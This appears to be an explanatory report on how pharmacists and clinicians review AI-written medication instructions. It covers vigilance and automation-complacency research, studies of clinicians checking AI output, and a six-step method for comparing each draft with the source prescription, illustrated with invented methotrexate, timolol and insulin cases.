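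Researchers still disagree about why reviewers catch fewer errors over time. Many use signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell a target from everything else) from the criterion (how sure the person needs to be before reporting one). A simple count of caught errors mixes the two. A pharmacist might catch fewer errors late in the day because she no longer notices that a dose looks odd, or because she notices but is less inclined to call the prescriber about something that is probably fine.

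Experiments in the 1960s supported both explanations. Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report a target but no worse at recognising one, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a real loss of sensitivity. Jerison and Pickett raised another possibility in 1963, that people stop looking for a while.

*Beyond detection rate* warns that a detection rate alone can't separate these explanations. It helps to also count false alarms, which are a reviewer's queries about instructions that turn out to be correct. If she becomes reluctant to raise doubts, she should raise fewer false alarms and catch fewer errors. The same thing happens if she stops reading, so even the two counts together may not show which explanation is right.

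Mackworth's clock experiment carries over to draft review least well of the classic experiments. The double jump lasted only an instant, so anyone who looked away missed it, whereas a draft stays on the screen until the reviewer acts on it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for radiologists, whose images remain visible until they choose to move on. A reviewer also sets her own pace and has to act on every item, while the people watching the clock had almost nothing to do. There is no good reason to think that review becomes unsafe after exactly 30 minutes. The result about urging still matters, because a notice that says "Please check carefully" is usually the easiest remedy to add.

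### Reliable tools and busy reviewers

Research on complacency began with people who supervise machines, such as pilots. In a typical experiment, volunteers in a flight simulator are responsible for several tasks at once. A computer handles one of them, and the volunteers have to notice when it fails.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this work in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that people become complacent when other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not eliminate it. An experienced pharmacist therefore can't assume she is immune, even though her knowledge helps her notice a wrong word like "Moses".

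More reliable automation makes reviewers less careful. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people who performed the task by hand. This suggests a risk for pharmacies that replace typing with accepting a suggestion.

Unlike a volunteer in a flight simulation, who can ignore the automated task completely, a reviewer has to respond to a draft that needs her approval. She can only check it less thoroughly, and a record of approvals would not show that she had.

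Other tasks, such as answering the telephone and serving patients at the counter, compete for a reviewer's attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks to do at once, and they are at the end of a shift. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* adds fatigue, repetitive work and pressure to these conditions. Both papers discuss medical AI in general, and neither quantifies how much worse a hurried reviewer does with medication instructions.

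A reviewer who cut part of the review would skip comparing the AI-written draft with the prescription. She has to read the draft to know what she is approving, but the comparison takes extra time and on most days changes nothing. With 40 prescriptions waiting, she can leave it out and see no bad result.

Interruptions may help or harm a review, depending on when they come. Breaks helped the people watching Mackworth's clock, and a pause between prescriptions may do the same for a pharmacist. But if the telephone rings when she has compared the dose and not yet the frequency, she may come back believing she had finished and approve the draft. The clock experiments can't show how often this happens, because a person watching a clock has no half-finished comparison to lose track of.

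### How a better model can let more errors through

The number of errors that reach patients depends on the AI and the reviewer together:

Errors reaching patients = instructions × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The last term is the share of errors the reviewer misses. The table uses invented figures for a clinic that sends out 200 AI-written instructions and replaces its model with a better one.

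| | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 200 | 200 |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Drafts with an error | 4 | 1 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 50% |
| Errors reaching patients | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A result of 0.4 means an average of two errors in every five batches of 200. The better model makes a quarter as many mistakes, but slightly more mistakes reach patients because the reviewer now misses half of them instead of one in ten.

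Detection can fall quite a long way before this happens. With a quarter as many errors, the reviewer can miss four times the share she used to, 40% instead of 10%, and the result is still 0.4. The better model therefore does more harm than the old one only if her detection rate drops below 60%. (The formula counts all errors equally, so a daily dose of methotrexate weighs no more than a missing "with water".)

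A real reviewer may not get that much worse. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as tools became rarer, but people missed far fewer tools in total because there were far fewer to find. At those rates, people would miss 35 tools in 1,000 displays when half the displays have one, and 3 when 1% do. Fleck and Mitroff found the same pattern. When the share of displays with tools fell fivefold, from 10% to 2%, the miss rate without corrections rose by a factor of only 1.6.

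In the invented example, errors fall fourfold while the miss rate rises fivefold. Rarity did not have nearly that large an effect in either experiment. The game data come closer. Players missed 8% of the more common items and 73% of the ultra-rare ones, but those were different items, and some may have been harder to see. A better model will probably reduce the number of errors that reach patients unless something else, such as complacency or a larger workload, also makes the reviewer less careful. A clinic could easily increase the workload by giving each reviewer more drafts because the new model makes fewer errors.

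### Reading less on purpose

Reading instructions less closely when they are usually right can be a sensible use of time. A pharmacist who checks every "take 1 tablet once a day" as slowly as a methotrexate prescription has less time for the methotrexate, for interactions between medicines and for patients.

According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, researchers generally agree that a person is complacent when she checks less often than she should and something goes wrong as a result. Applying this definition requires knowing how much checking is enough. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to work this out for a flight simulation with one automated task. In that model, the best pattern of checking was the same however reliable the automation was, so the result does not support reading less because a tool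 is good. The answer could be different in a pharmacy, where checking takes a different amount of effort and missed errors have different consequences.

We could distinguish a sensible reduction in checking from complacency by whether reviewers still concentrate on the risky instructions. Suppose the better model again has one expected error in 200 instructions, and 40 of them are risky because they involve high-alert medicines or unusual directions. Those 40 account for 0.9 of the expected error, and the other 160 account for 0.1. These figures are also invented.

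| Reviewer's detection rate | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|
| 50% on everything | 0.5 |
| 90% on the 40 risky instructions, 10% on the rest | 0.18 |
| 10% on the 40 risky instructions, 90% on the rest | 0.82 |

A reviewer who reads 40 instructions carefully and skims 160 does much better here than one who reads all 200 half-heartedly. A clinic could check its own records for this pattern. If time spent on routine drafts falls over several months while time spent on insulin and methotrexate drafts stays the same, the reviewer is probably skimming selectively. If both fall, complacency is the better explanation. Time is only a rough guide, since a person can stare at a screen without reading it. Estimating the share of errors a reviewer catches takes a separate test.

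Selective checking also depends on the reviewer knowing roughly where the errors are, and her experience can mislead her. She doesn't see the errors she misses, so the tool seems more reliable as her checking gets worse. Unless a patient or a colleague reports the mistake, she doesn't get the feedback that helped the people watching Mackworth's clock.

The reviewer also has to use the prescription, not the draft, to decide which instructions to read closely. If the AI changes "once weekly" to "once daily", the draft looks like one of the 160 routine ones, and a reviewer who decides from the draft will skim it.

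## What studies of clinicians checking AI output have found

No published study seems to report what share of errors clinicians catch when they review AI-written patient instructions. In some of the closest studies, researchers planted errors and counted how many the participants caught, but the participants were entering prescriptions or looking at pictures of pills. In others, clinicians edited text that an AI had written for patients or for medical records, but nobody had counted the errors beforehand.

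### Prescribing with faulty alerts

The oldest of these studies, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), predates chatbots. It tested software that shows an alert when a prescription looks dangerous. 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree each entered a list of medicines for each of nine invented patients. Every list included one genuine error, such as a harmful dose or a medicine that interacts dangerously with another.

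In three of the cases, the software gave no alerts, and the students knew nothing was checking their work. In another three, it flagged the real error. In the remaining three, it missed the real error and flagged a safe medicine instead.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the real error | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

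Correct alerts helped students a great deal. But when the software missed an error, students missed it far more often than they did with no software. They also followed most false alerts and left out medicines that patients needed.

The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should "always double check with the inbuilt drug information reference", which they could open from the alert. This fits the finding from Mackworth's clock experiments that urging people to pay attention does little.

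Part of the 77.8% may have arisen because every case with a missing alert also had a false one. A student who had just dealt with the false alert may have felt that the problem in that case was solved. The study design can't separate this effect from students simply assuming that no alert meant no problem.

Lyell and colleagues also interrupted some of the cases with a dose calculation and found no effect on how many errors the students missed. One reason they suggest is that half-finished orders stayed on the screen and showed the students where they had stopped. Pharmacists interrupted while comparing a draft with a prescription usually have no such marker, so the result is only mildly reassuring for them.

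The percentages themselves shouldn't be applied to a pharmacy, because the participants were students, only seven of them had any training in electronic prescribing, and no real patient could be harmed. The students also wrote the prescriptions and the software checked them, while a reviewer of AI-written instructions checks what the software wrote. The reviewer knows that checking is her job, whereas the students could more easily leave it to the alerts.

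### Pharmacists checking pills with an AI aid

A later experiment tested 30 qualified pharmacists. Three papers from 2025 report different aspects of it, so they count as one study. The main results are in Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*.

The pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference picture of the right medicine, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each did 100 of these checks with an AI aid and 100 without, and 24 bottles in each set held the wrong medicine. The aid showed a tick or a cross for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score (the groove pressed into some tablets). Four ticks meant "accept". Half the pharmacists also saw a graph of how certain the AI was. The software made 50 predictions for each photograph, and the graph showed a single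 green bar when the predictions matched and a spread of colours when they didn't.

Overall, the pharmacists decided correctly in 91.3% of tasks without help, 93.1% with the aid that showed uncertainty and 94.2% with the aid that didn't. Accuracy differed greatly between kinds of task, and the table gives the share of correct decisions for each. The unaided figures are repeated because those tasks came with no advice to divide them by.

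| Bottle and AI advice | Tasks per pharmacist with AI | No AI | AI with uncertainty graph | AI without graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medicine, AI says reject | 22 | 81.2% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| Wrong medicine, AI says accept | 2 | 81.2% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| Right medicine, AI says accept | 60 | 94.6% | 94.1% | 99.2% |
| Right medicine, AI says reject | 16 | 94.6% | 86.2% | 81.2% |

The first two rows together give the detection rate for wrong medicines, which was about 95% with the graph, 91% with the plain aid and 81% without help. The plain aid had higher overall accuracy than the graph despite its lower detection rate, because overall accuracy counts a needless rejection the same as a wrong medicine that reaches a patient. Readers given a single accuracy figure for a review system therefore need to know which kind of mistake it mostly reflects.

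The second row, where the AI approved the wrong medicine, matters most for patient safety but has the least data. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so each group made 30 decisions. Pharmacists with the graph let 5 of the 30 through, and those without it let 7 through. Lester and colleagues conclude that the graph acted as a safeguard against bad advice, but a difference of two decisions could easily be due to chance.

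Another finding gives reason to doubt that conclusion. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, report that when the AI approved a wrong medicine, the graph showed the AI as highly certain, so it can't have warned anyone about those bottles. Pais and colleagues found the same problem with text, as their model's confidence scores were misleadingly high on difficult prescriptions.

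A more likely explanation is that the graph made the pharmacists more cautious in general. When the AI correctly approved a bottle, pharmacists who saw the graph rejected it 5.9% of the time, compared with 0.8% for those who didn't. Pharmacists who reject more of the bottles the AI approves will also catch a few more of its errors.

Neither group did much worse on wrongly approved bottles than the pharmacists did without help. That is more encouraging than the result for Lyell's students, but with only 30 decisions, the true rate behind the 76.7% could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The unaided tasks also used different photographs, which may have been easier or harder.

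Bad advice clearly did lead pharmacists to reject correct bottles. When the AI told them to reject a correct bottle, pharmacists with the plain aid did so in nearly one case in five, while without help they rejected only about one in 20. Each group made 240 of these decisions, so this finding is more reliable. Some of this caution may be sensible, because rechecking a correct bottle takes a little time and a wrong medicine can injure somebody.

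The experiment's conditions probably helped the pharmacists stay alert. Almost a quarter of the bottles were wrong, while Lester and colleagues cite an error rate of 1.5% for dispensed prescriptions. The AI normally identifies 98.5% of pills correctly, but they chose images that lowered this to 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough of its mistakes. (In three of the remaining tasks, it named the wrong drug but still gave the right advice.) People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so pharmacists checking an accurate tool in a real pharmacy might be less watchful than these 30 were.

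After every task with the AI, the pharmacists also learned whether they had decided correctly, and Kim and colleagues asked how much they trusted the AI. Trust fell more after the AI made a mistake than it rose after good advice, and it fell most when the AI had approved a wrong medicine. Pharmacists seldom get such feedback at work, so their trust may not fall when it should.

### Where the pharmacists looked

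In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the pharmacists' webcams to track where they looked during the same tasks. Without AI, pharmacists looked first at the reference picture in 74% of tasks and at the filled bottle in the rest. With AI, they looked first at the ticks and crosses in about 42% of tasks, whether or not they also had the graph. In many tasks, pharmacists therefore saw the AI's opinion before forming their own.

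Clinicians still looked at the pills when they had the aid. The median time spent on the photograph of the bottle was 0.80 seconds both without AI and with the plain aid, and 0.92 seconds with the graph. This is some reassurance that clinicians won't ignore the original when an AI verdict is on the screen, although they may have looked at the photograph without comparing it with the verdict.

Pharmacists also looked at the pills for longer when the advice was wrong, 1.30 seconds against 0.81. However, 16 of the 18 pieces of wrong advice were false warnings about correct bottles, and a red cross naturally makes a person look again, so the difference doesn't show that pharmacists sensed the AI's mistakes. It also gives almost no evidence of how long they looked in the two dangerous cases, in which every tick was green.

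Tsai and colleagues do not report whether the pharmacists' gaze changed over the 200 tasks. Their data could support a rough analysis, since half the pharmacists used the AI in the first hundred tasks and half in the second. However, everyone saw the same images in the same order within each hundred, so a change between early and late tasks might come from the images. The session lasted about an hour, which is long enough to study tiredness but much too short to study how reviewers change over several months.

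Matching pills is also easier than checking a patient instruction because the pharmacist can see both pictures and every feature that matters. A reviewer of an instruction has to translate shorthand and notice omissions, which the pill experiment did not test.

### What clinicians say about their own checking

For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2026. Of the 126 people whose answers they analysed, 56 used generative AI at least once a week to draft, edit, summarise or translate clinical documents. Half of these 56 were doctors in training, and nearly all used ChatGPT. Most used AI to write referral or discharge letters, and 46% used it for patient information material, the category closest to medication instructions.

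The regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of the AI's outputs line by line before putting them into the record. Thirty-six of them (64.3%) had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety. The questionnaire gave a wrong drug or dose as an example.

People who trusted the AI's accuracy more tended to check less. The correlation was −0.31, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect negative one, so trust explains only a small part of the differences in how much people checked. Trust was not especially high, averaging 44 out of 100. Nearly three-quarters of the regular users were concerned about factual errors, about the same share as among colleagues who rarely or never used AI, but the regular users still left three documents in ten without a line-by-line check.

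Respondents who had encountered a serious error reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for those who hadn't. Stoiacovici and colleagues see this as a sign that experience of failure makes people more careful. A simpler explanation is that people who check more find more errors. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers acknowledge that it also can't show whether trust leads to less checking or less checking leads to trust.

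The 70.3% figure is also hard to interpret as a measure of safety. It is based on people's own estimates, and fewer than half of the staff invited returned the questionnaire. "Line by line" could mean comparing the draft with the patient's record or just reading it carefully. The figure doesn't show whether people were checking selectively or had become complacent.

### Editing AI-written answers to patients

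In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors at an Indian hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, a second edited a draft by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a third told the AI how to change its draft. Two other doctors then rated each answer without knowing how it had been written.

Doctors who could edit the drafts directly changed only 34 of the 144, and those who gave instructions to the AI changed 51. Both groups sent most drafts exactly as the AI had written them. That would be fine if most were right, and the doctors said they generally were.

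Some of the drafts that went out unchanged contained advice the doctor didn't agree with. One doctor described a draft that said patients could wash their hair a week after surgery. He tells his own patients to wait two weeks, but he left the sentence alone because it was "not completely wrong". Nobody would log this as an error, but the patient gets the AI's advice under the doctor's name and presumably assumes that the reviewed text is the doctor's own opinion.

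The doctors did catch some plain mistakes. The draft answered no to the question of whether surgeons put a needle in the eye. One doctor changed this to yes. Another told the AI to remove the false sentence, which may have left the patient without a direct answer. A third noticed advice to fast for six hours before the operation, when two hours is enough under local anaesthetic. All three were correcting facts that an eye surgeon knows from daily work. A pharmacist reviewing food advice for a medicine she rarely dispenses would have no such knowledge to help her notice an error.

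Across both methods, the doctors deleted redundant detail 63 times and corrected wrong or ambiguous content 27 times. A clinic that treats the number of edits as evidence of careful review would therefore mostly be counting cuts to wordy text.

When doctors could edit drafts directly, they spent an average of 28 seconds on each answer. They spent 50 seconds on the answers they changed, about as long as writing one from scratch. These averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged, which is enough to read a draft of about 60 words once but leaves little time to look anything up.

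The AI-assisted answers were better than those the doctors wrote from scratch. Raters judged 14 of the answers written from scratch to be harmful, compared with 7 of the directly edited ones and 5 of those changed by instruction. The doctors' own answers were also shorter, at about 90 characters compared with more than 330. When a patient asked about rest after surgery, one doctor wrote "You can resume your daily activities," and the answer scored badly. A quickly reviewed AI draft may well be safer than what a busy doctor would otherwise type.

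A doctor had seen each of those 7 harmful answers and could have changed it. Nobody rated the drafts before the doctors saw them, so we can't tell whether the 7 were most of the harmful drafts or only a small share. The experiment compares the final texts well, but it doesn't measure how often doctors caught harmful drafts.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' online portal messages. In three of the studies, which took place in working record systems, clinicians were free to ignore the drafts and initially used between 12% and 20% of them. In one of the three, they sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

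An unused draft can't hurt anyone, but low use doesn't show that clinicians were spotting errors, since the complaints that Hu and colleagues collected were about tone and relevance as well as accuracy. Replying to messages also differs from reviewing medication instructions. A doctor who dislikes a drafted message can type two lines herself. A reviewer with a queue of prescriptions has to send an instruction for every one, and using the draft is the quickest way to do it, so the Indian experiment is probably the better guide to her behaviour.

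The review by Hu and colleagues also describes a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which cancer specialists assessed GPT-4's replies to 100 invented patient messages. About 7% of the replies would have carried a risk of severe harm or death if a clinician had sent them unedited. GPT-4 is now an old model and cancer patients' questions are unusually risky, so the figure shouldn't be applied to a current tool that rewrites prescriptions.

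### Medication edits in AI-written notes

Software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note is now common, and research on it provides the best evidence that reviewers correct medication details. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at a Californian health system. They divided the changes into 713 units of one or more sentences and sorted each by content. Of these units, 195 (27.3%) involved medication, fewer than involved tests and procedures (40.0%) or symptoms (30.3%).

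Most of the medication edits added or corrected a dose, frequency, route or other detail of how to take the drug. In one example, the clinician changed the draft's "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy medicine). AI gets these same details wrong when it rewrites prescriptions, and busy clinicians corrected them here during ordinary work.

Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that a clinician had edited, so we don't know how many such errors clinicians left in place. The sample excluded any note that a clinician approved without reading. Also, not every edit corrects an error. A doctor may add a dose that nobody said aloud during the visit, or change her mind about the treatment.

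These clinicians also had an advantage over many reviewers of patient instructions, since they had just seen the patient. An instruction to take "one pump" of an epilepsy tablet looks absurd to the doctor who prescribed it. Prescribers who review instructions for their own prescriptions have much the same advantage, but pharmacists have only the source prescription and whatever else is on the screen.

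*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a study that compared errors in speech-recognition notes before and after human review. Human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These percentages are presumably the share of notes with at least one such error, in which case human review removed all of these errors from nearly nine in ten of the affected notes.

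That is strong evidence in favour of review, and the laboratory research on inattention doesn't show that checking is useless. But six in ten of these notes had serious errors before review, which is frequent enough to keep a reviewer looking. Speech recognition also often leaves a word that makes no sense in its sentence, and such a word is usually easier to notice than a language model's errors.

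Even speech recognition can produce errors that read naturally. O'Kane and colleagues describe a test in which it changed an orthodontist's instruction to wear a facemask (a brace worn outside the mouth) from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. A reviewer who didn't know the treatment could miss the error.

The nine-in-ten figure may be too optimistic for AI-written text, especially where the main danger is a missing "for 7 days" or "as needed". O'Kane and colleagues report that omissions account for most of the errors in notes written by language models, with one set of estimates putting omissions at 3.45% of transcript sentences and hallucinations at 1.47% of note sentences. Simulation studies suggest that reviewers find omissions particularly hard to spot.

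### The same reviewers over time

The most useful study of complacency would follow the same reviewers for weeks or months and test them at intervals with known errors. No such study appears to exist for medication instructions. Lyell's students and the Michigan pharmacists each took part in a short experiment, and the Indian doctors' answers came from two sessions.

The closest long-term study, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), measures how often clinicians used AI drafts, not how well they checked them. It analyses the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the AI's draft replies to patients overall, and use rose from 12% to 20% as the health system improved the prompts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received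 a reply, which left staff with a good deal of extra text to read.

In one of the hospital studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, use of the drafts rose from 17.5% to 35.8% by the follow-up, although 17 nurses had joined the original group of doctors by then.

A rise like this could occur because the drafts improved or because clinicians grew used to them and let more through. The logs would look the same in both cases. Telling them apart would require knowing which drafts contained errors and checking whether clinicians caught those errors as often in the tenth month as in the first.

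## How to check one AI-written instruction

Comparing an AI-written draft with the source prescription takes six steps. The steps are based on research into how nurses and pharmacists check medicines and on the kinds of error AI makes, but no trial seems to have tested the whole sequence on AI-written instructions.

### The steps in order

Before starting, the reviewer needs the source prescription, the name and strength of the medicine, and a drug reference she trusts.

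1. Read the source prescription before the draft and put its meaning into words. A short note such as "left eye, twice a day" is enough. Once she has seen the draft, the AI's reading of an abbreviation will seem the natural one. This is also the time to ask whether the prescription makes sense for this medicine and this patient, because the later steps take it as correct.
2. Look up any doubtful abbreviation in a reference. The AI's own explanation is no help, since a model that turned "tiw" into "three times a day" will probably explain it the same way. If the reference gives two meanings and neither the medicine nor the patient's record settles the matter, the reviewer has to ask the prescriber.
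3. Compare the drug, dose, route, frequency, duration and warnings one at a time, finding the words for each in both texts. This catches the single changed word in an otherwise correct sentence. For tablets, it helps to multiply the number by the strength and work out the total for a day or a week.
4. Go through the prescription again and tick off each item that appears in the draft. Anything left over, such as "for 7 days" or "prn pain", is an omission.
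5. Go through the draft in the same way and find the origin of each phrase. "By mouth" may come from the prescription and "on an empty stomach" from the official leaflet. Remove any advice that has neither behind it.
6. Approve the draft, edit it, reject it or ask the prescriber.

A reviewer should edit the draft when the prescription or the reference shows how to correct the AI's error. If the draft has several errors or seems to describe another medicine, it is safer to reject it and write the instruction from scratch, because a reviewer who has just fixed two mistakes may feel that she has finished checking. If the prescription itself is unclear, editing the draft can't fix the problem, and the prescriber has to clarify what it means. After any edit, the reviewer should compare the final text with the prescription again, because editing can introduce new errors, as it did at the pharmacy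 that Zheng and colleagues studied.

### Why the prescription comes first

Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, separate three activities that hospitals often group together as checking. They define a check as comparing information from two sources, such as a prescription and a label. In a plausibility review, a clinician uses her own knowledge to judge whether the information is right. The third activity is generating information, for example by calculating a dose or counting pills.

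Someone who knows a colleague's pill count before starting her own is likely to arrive at the same number. Pfeiffer and colleagues therefore want her to count and write down her number before comparing the two. Reading shorthand is similar, because the reviewer has to work out a meaning that isn't written in plain words.

The reviewer has to read one text before the other, so the first will create some expectations about the second. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest weakening these expectations by making the text less meaningful, for instance by reading the digits of an infusion rate from right to left. Comparing the parts of a direction in reverse, starting with the duration and frequency, might help in the same way, but this is a guess.

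Comparing and judging may also interfere with each other. Pfeiffer and colleagues cite a study in which a checklist question meant to prompt critical thinking did not help nurses find clinical errors. They suspect that people struggle to switch directly from mechanical matching to reflection, and they recommend doing the two at different times or in different places. Doing all six steps in one sitting doesn't separate them, but a pharmacy could come closer by having the pharmacist judge the prescription when it arrives and compare the draft with it later.

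Shortened checklists tend to leave out the less obvious steps. The full checklist in Indigital's guide for Indian doctors covers the spelling of medicine names, doses, timing, missing medicines and incorrect additions. The guide's 30-second version starts with the AI's text and doesn't mention additions, so a doctor who used only this version could easily miss a "with food" that the AI had invented.

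### Three worked prescriptions

These three cases are invented.

| Source prescription | AI-written instruction | What the prescriber meant |
|---|---|---|
| Methotrexate 2.5 mg, 4 tabs po once weekly | Take 4 tablets by mouth once daily. | 4 tablets once a week |
| Timolol eye drops, 1 gtt OS bid | Put 1 drop in your right eye twice a day. | 1 drop in the left eye twice a day |
| Insulin glargine 10 u hs (handwritten, sent by fax) | Inject 100 units under the skin at bedtime. | 10 units at bedtime |

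A clinician who skims the methotrexate draft can miss the error because the number of tablets and the route are correct, and most tablet directions end in "daily". In step 3, she catches it by comparing "weekly" in the prescription with "daily" in the draft. Four 2.5 mg tablets make 10 mg, so the patient would take 70 mg a week instead of the prescribed 10 mg.

Patients have taken methotrexate this way. *Low serum level and chronic toxicity for methotrexate* (Musameh, Al-Bakri and Ezzeldin, 2023) describes a 66-year-old woman who took 10 mg daily instead of weekly for a month, a total of about 300 mg rather than roughly 40 mg. She improved after doctors stopped the drug and gave her folinic acid, which counteracts it. Harm can also come much sooner. The patient in *Atypical Vesicular Skin Eruption Following a Low-Dose Methotrexate Dosing Error* took 15 mg, an ordinary weekly dose, on each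 of five consecutive days and developed mouth sores and skin blisters.

*Acute methotrexate toxicity in a patient with psoriasis* cites a study of four Danish registers that contained 173 methotrexate errors. Mistaken daily use accounted for 31% of them. Nearly two-thirds of the 173 errors caused harm, and nine patients died. Registers probably miss many harmless errors, so these figures overstate the danger of a typical mistake.

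The timolol draft looks normal because it gives an amount, a place and a frequency. But it says "right eye", and the order says "gtt" and "OS", which mean a drop and the left eye. A reviewer who wrote "left eye" at step 1 will notice the mismatch when she compares the route. If she reads the draft first, "OS" can seem to confirm "right eye", particularly since the abbreviation for the right eye, "OD", differs by only one letter. If she is unsure, she checks a reference at step 2. If the error gets through, the left eye goes untreated and the right eye gets a medicine it may not need.

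In the insulin prescription, the software that converted the fax into text misread the handwritten "u" as a zero, so the AI received "100 hs" and added "units", the usual measure for insulin. A reader who skims the draft sees a bedtime dose of insulin in units, and the number may look familiar because most insulin contains 100 units per millilitre. Comparing the draft with the converted text won't reveal the error, because the two agree. Only the fax shows it, so she has to read the fax itself at step 1.

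The other ambiguous abbreviation, "hs", almost certainly means "at bedtime". Glargine is a long-acting insulin that many patients inject at bedtime, and if "hs" meant "half-strength", the prescription wouldn't say when to inject it. If the prescription were for a rapid-acting insulin, which patients take with meals, "at bedtime" would be a reason to call the prescriber. Even with glargine, the reviewer should confirm the handwritten dose against the patient's record or with the prescriber, because the two possible readings of the dose differ tenfold. The words "under the skin" aren't in the prescription either, but they pass step 5 because the leaflet gives that route.

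### Reading aloud and translating back

A reviewer working alone can make skimming harder by reading aloud. The Learning Scientists' *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022) describes an experiment by Cushing and Bodner in which people proofread passages silently, aloud or in a hard-to-read font meant to slow them down and keep them from automatically skipping over errors. Their paper, *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)*, reports that only reading aloud helped.

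This wasn't a clinical task, and people who proofread a passage have no second text to compare it with. Reading a draft aloud may reveal a missing or garbled word, but "take 4 tablets by mouth once daily" sounds normal even when the prescription says once weekly. The reviewer would do better to read each part of the prescription aloud, followed by the same part of the draft, so that she says "once weekly" and then "once daily".

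Some nurses do this check in pairs. Pfeiffer and colleagues describe one nurse reading the prescription aloud while the other checks the label. The second nurse then reads the label back while the first checks the prescription. Pfeiffer and colleagues don't report how many errors this catches. At a busy pharmacy counter, reading aloud would let other customers hear what the patient takes.

In back-translation, the reviewer covers the prescription, rewrites the draft in prescription shorthand and compares her version with the original. The methotrexate draft becomes "4 tabs po daily", which clearly doesn't match "4 tabs po once weekly". The timolol draft becomes "1 gtt OD bid", which differs from the original by a single letter. Not every difference is an error, since prescribers write the same direction in many ways, and "q12h" may be an acceptable match for "bid".

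Translators of questionnaires have long used a similar method, but the evidence for using back-translation on prescriptions is indirect. The method has the reviewer produce her own version before comparing, as Pfeiffer and colleagues recommend for pill counts. The nursing trials described below tested second checkers, not back-translation. The method also depends on the reviewer's knowledge of shorthand. If she mistakenly believes that OS means the right eye, she will turn an incorrect "right eye" back into "OS", see that it matches the original, and miss the error.

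### A second person's check

In an independent double check, two people check separately. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) advises the second nurse to work directly from the original order and to look at the first nurse's result only after finishing her own check. For a patient instruction, the second reviewer would get the prescription and the draft, but not the first reviewer's notes or verdict.

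Hospitals rarely manage independent double checks. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports on 298 nurses observed giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 doses, but nurses checked only 36 of these (1.0%) independently. For 92.5%, the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the check, which the researchers call a primed check. They found no clear link between the required double checks and fewer errors.

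That result is evidence against primed checks, but 36 independent checks are too few to show whether independence helps. The odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses chose to do an optional double check. They may have paid more attention to a check they had chosen, or more careful nurses may have chosen to do one more often.

The wider evidence on double checks is also limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) is a review of 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that the lack of good studies was no reason for hospitals to give up selective double checks.

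A simulation trial from March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested independent checks directly. In each of 41 two-hour sessions, two nurses gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes with an independent second check.

| Errors caught | One nurse | Two nurses, independently |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under 5 years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
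| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The second check helped overall, but only experienced nurses clearly benefited. The drop among newer nurses could be due to chance.

The gain was smaller than simple arithmetic would predict. If one nurse misses about a third of errors and a second nurse misses a third of those, together they should catch about 89%. The pairs in the trial caught 78%. Some errors were probably hard for everybody to spot, so the second nurse would often miss the same ones. The researchers also found social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Newer nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

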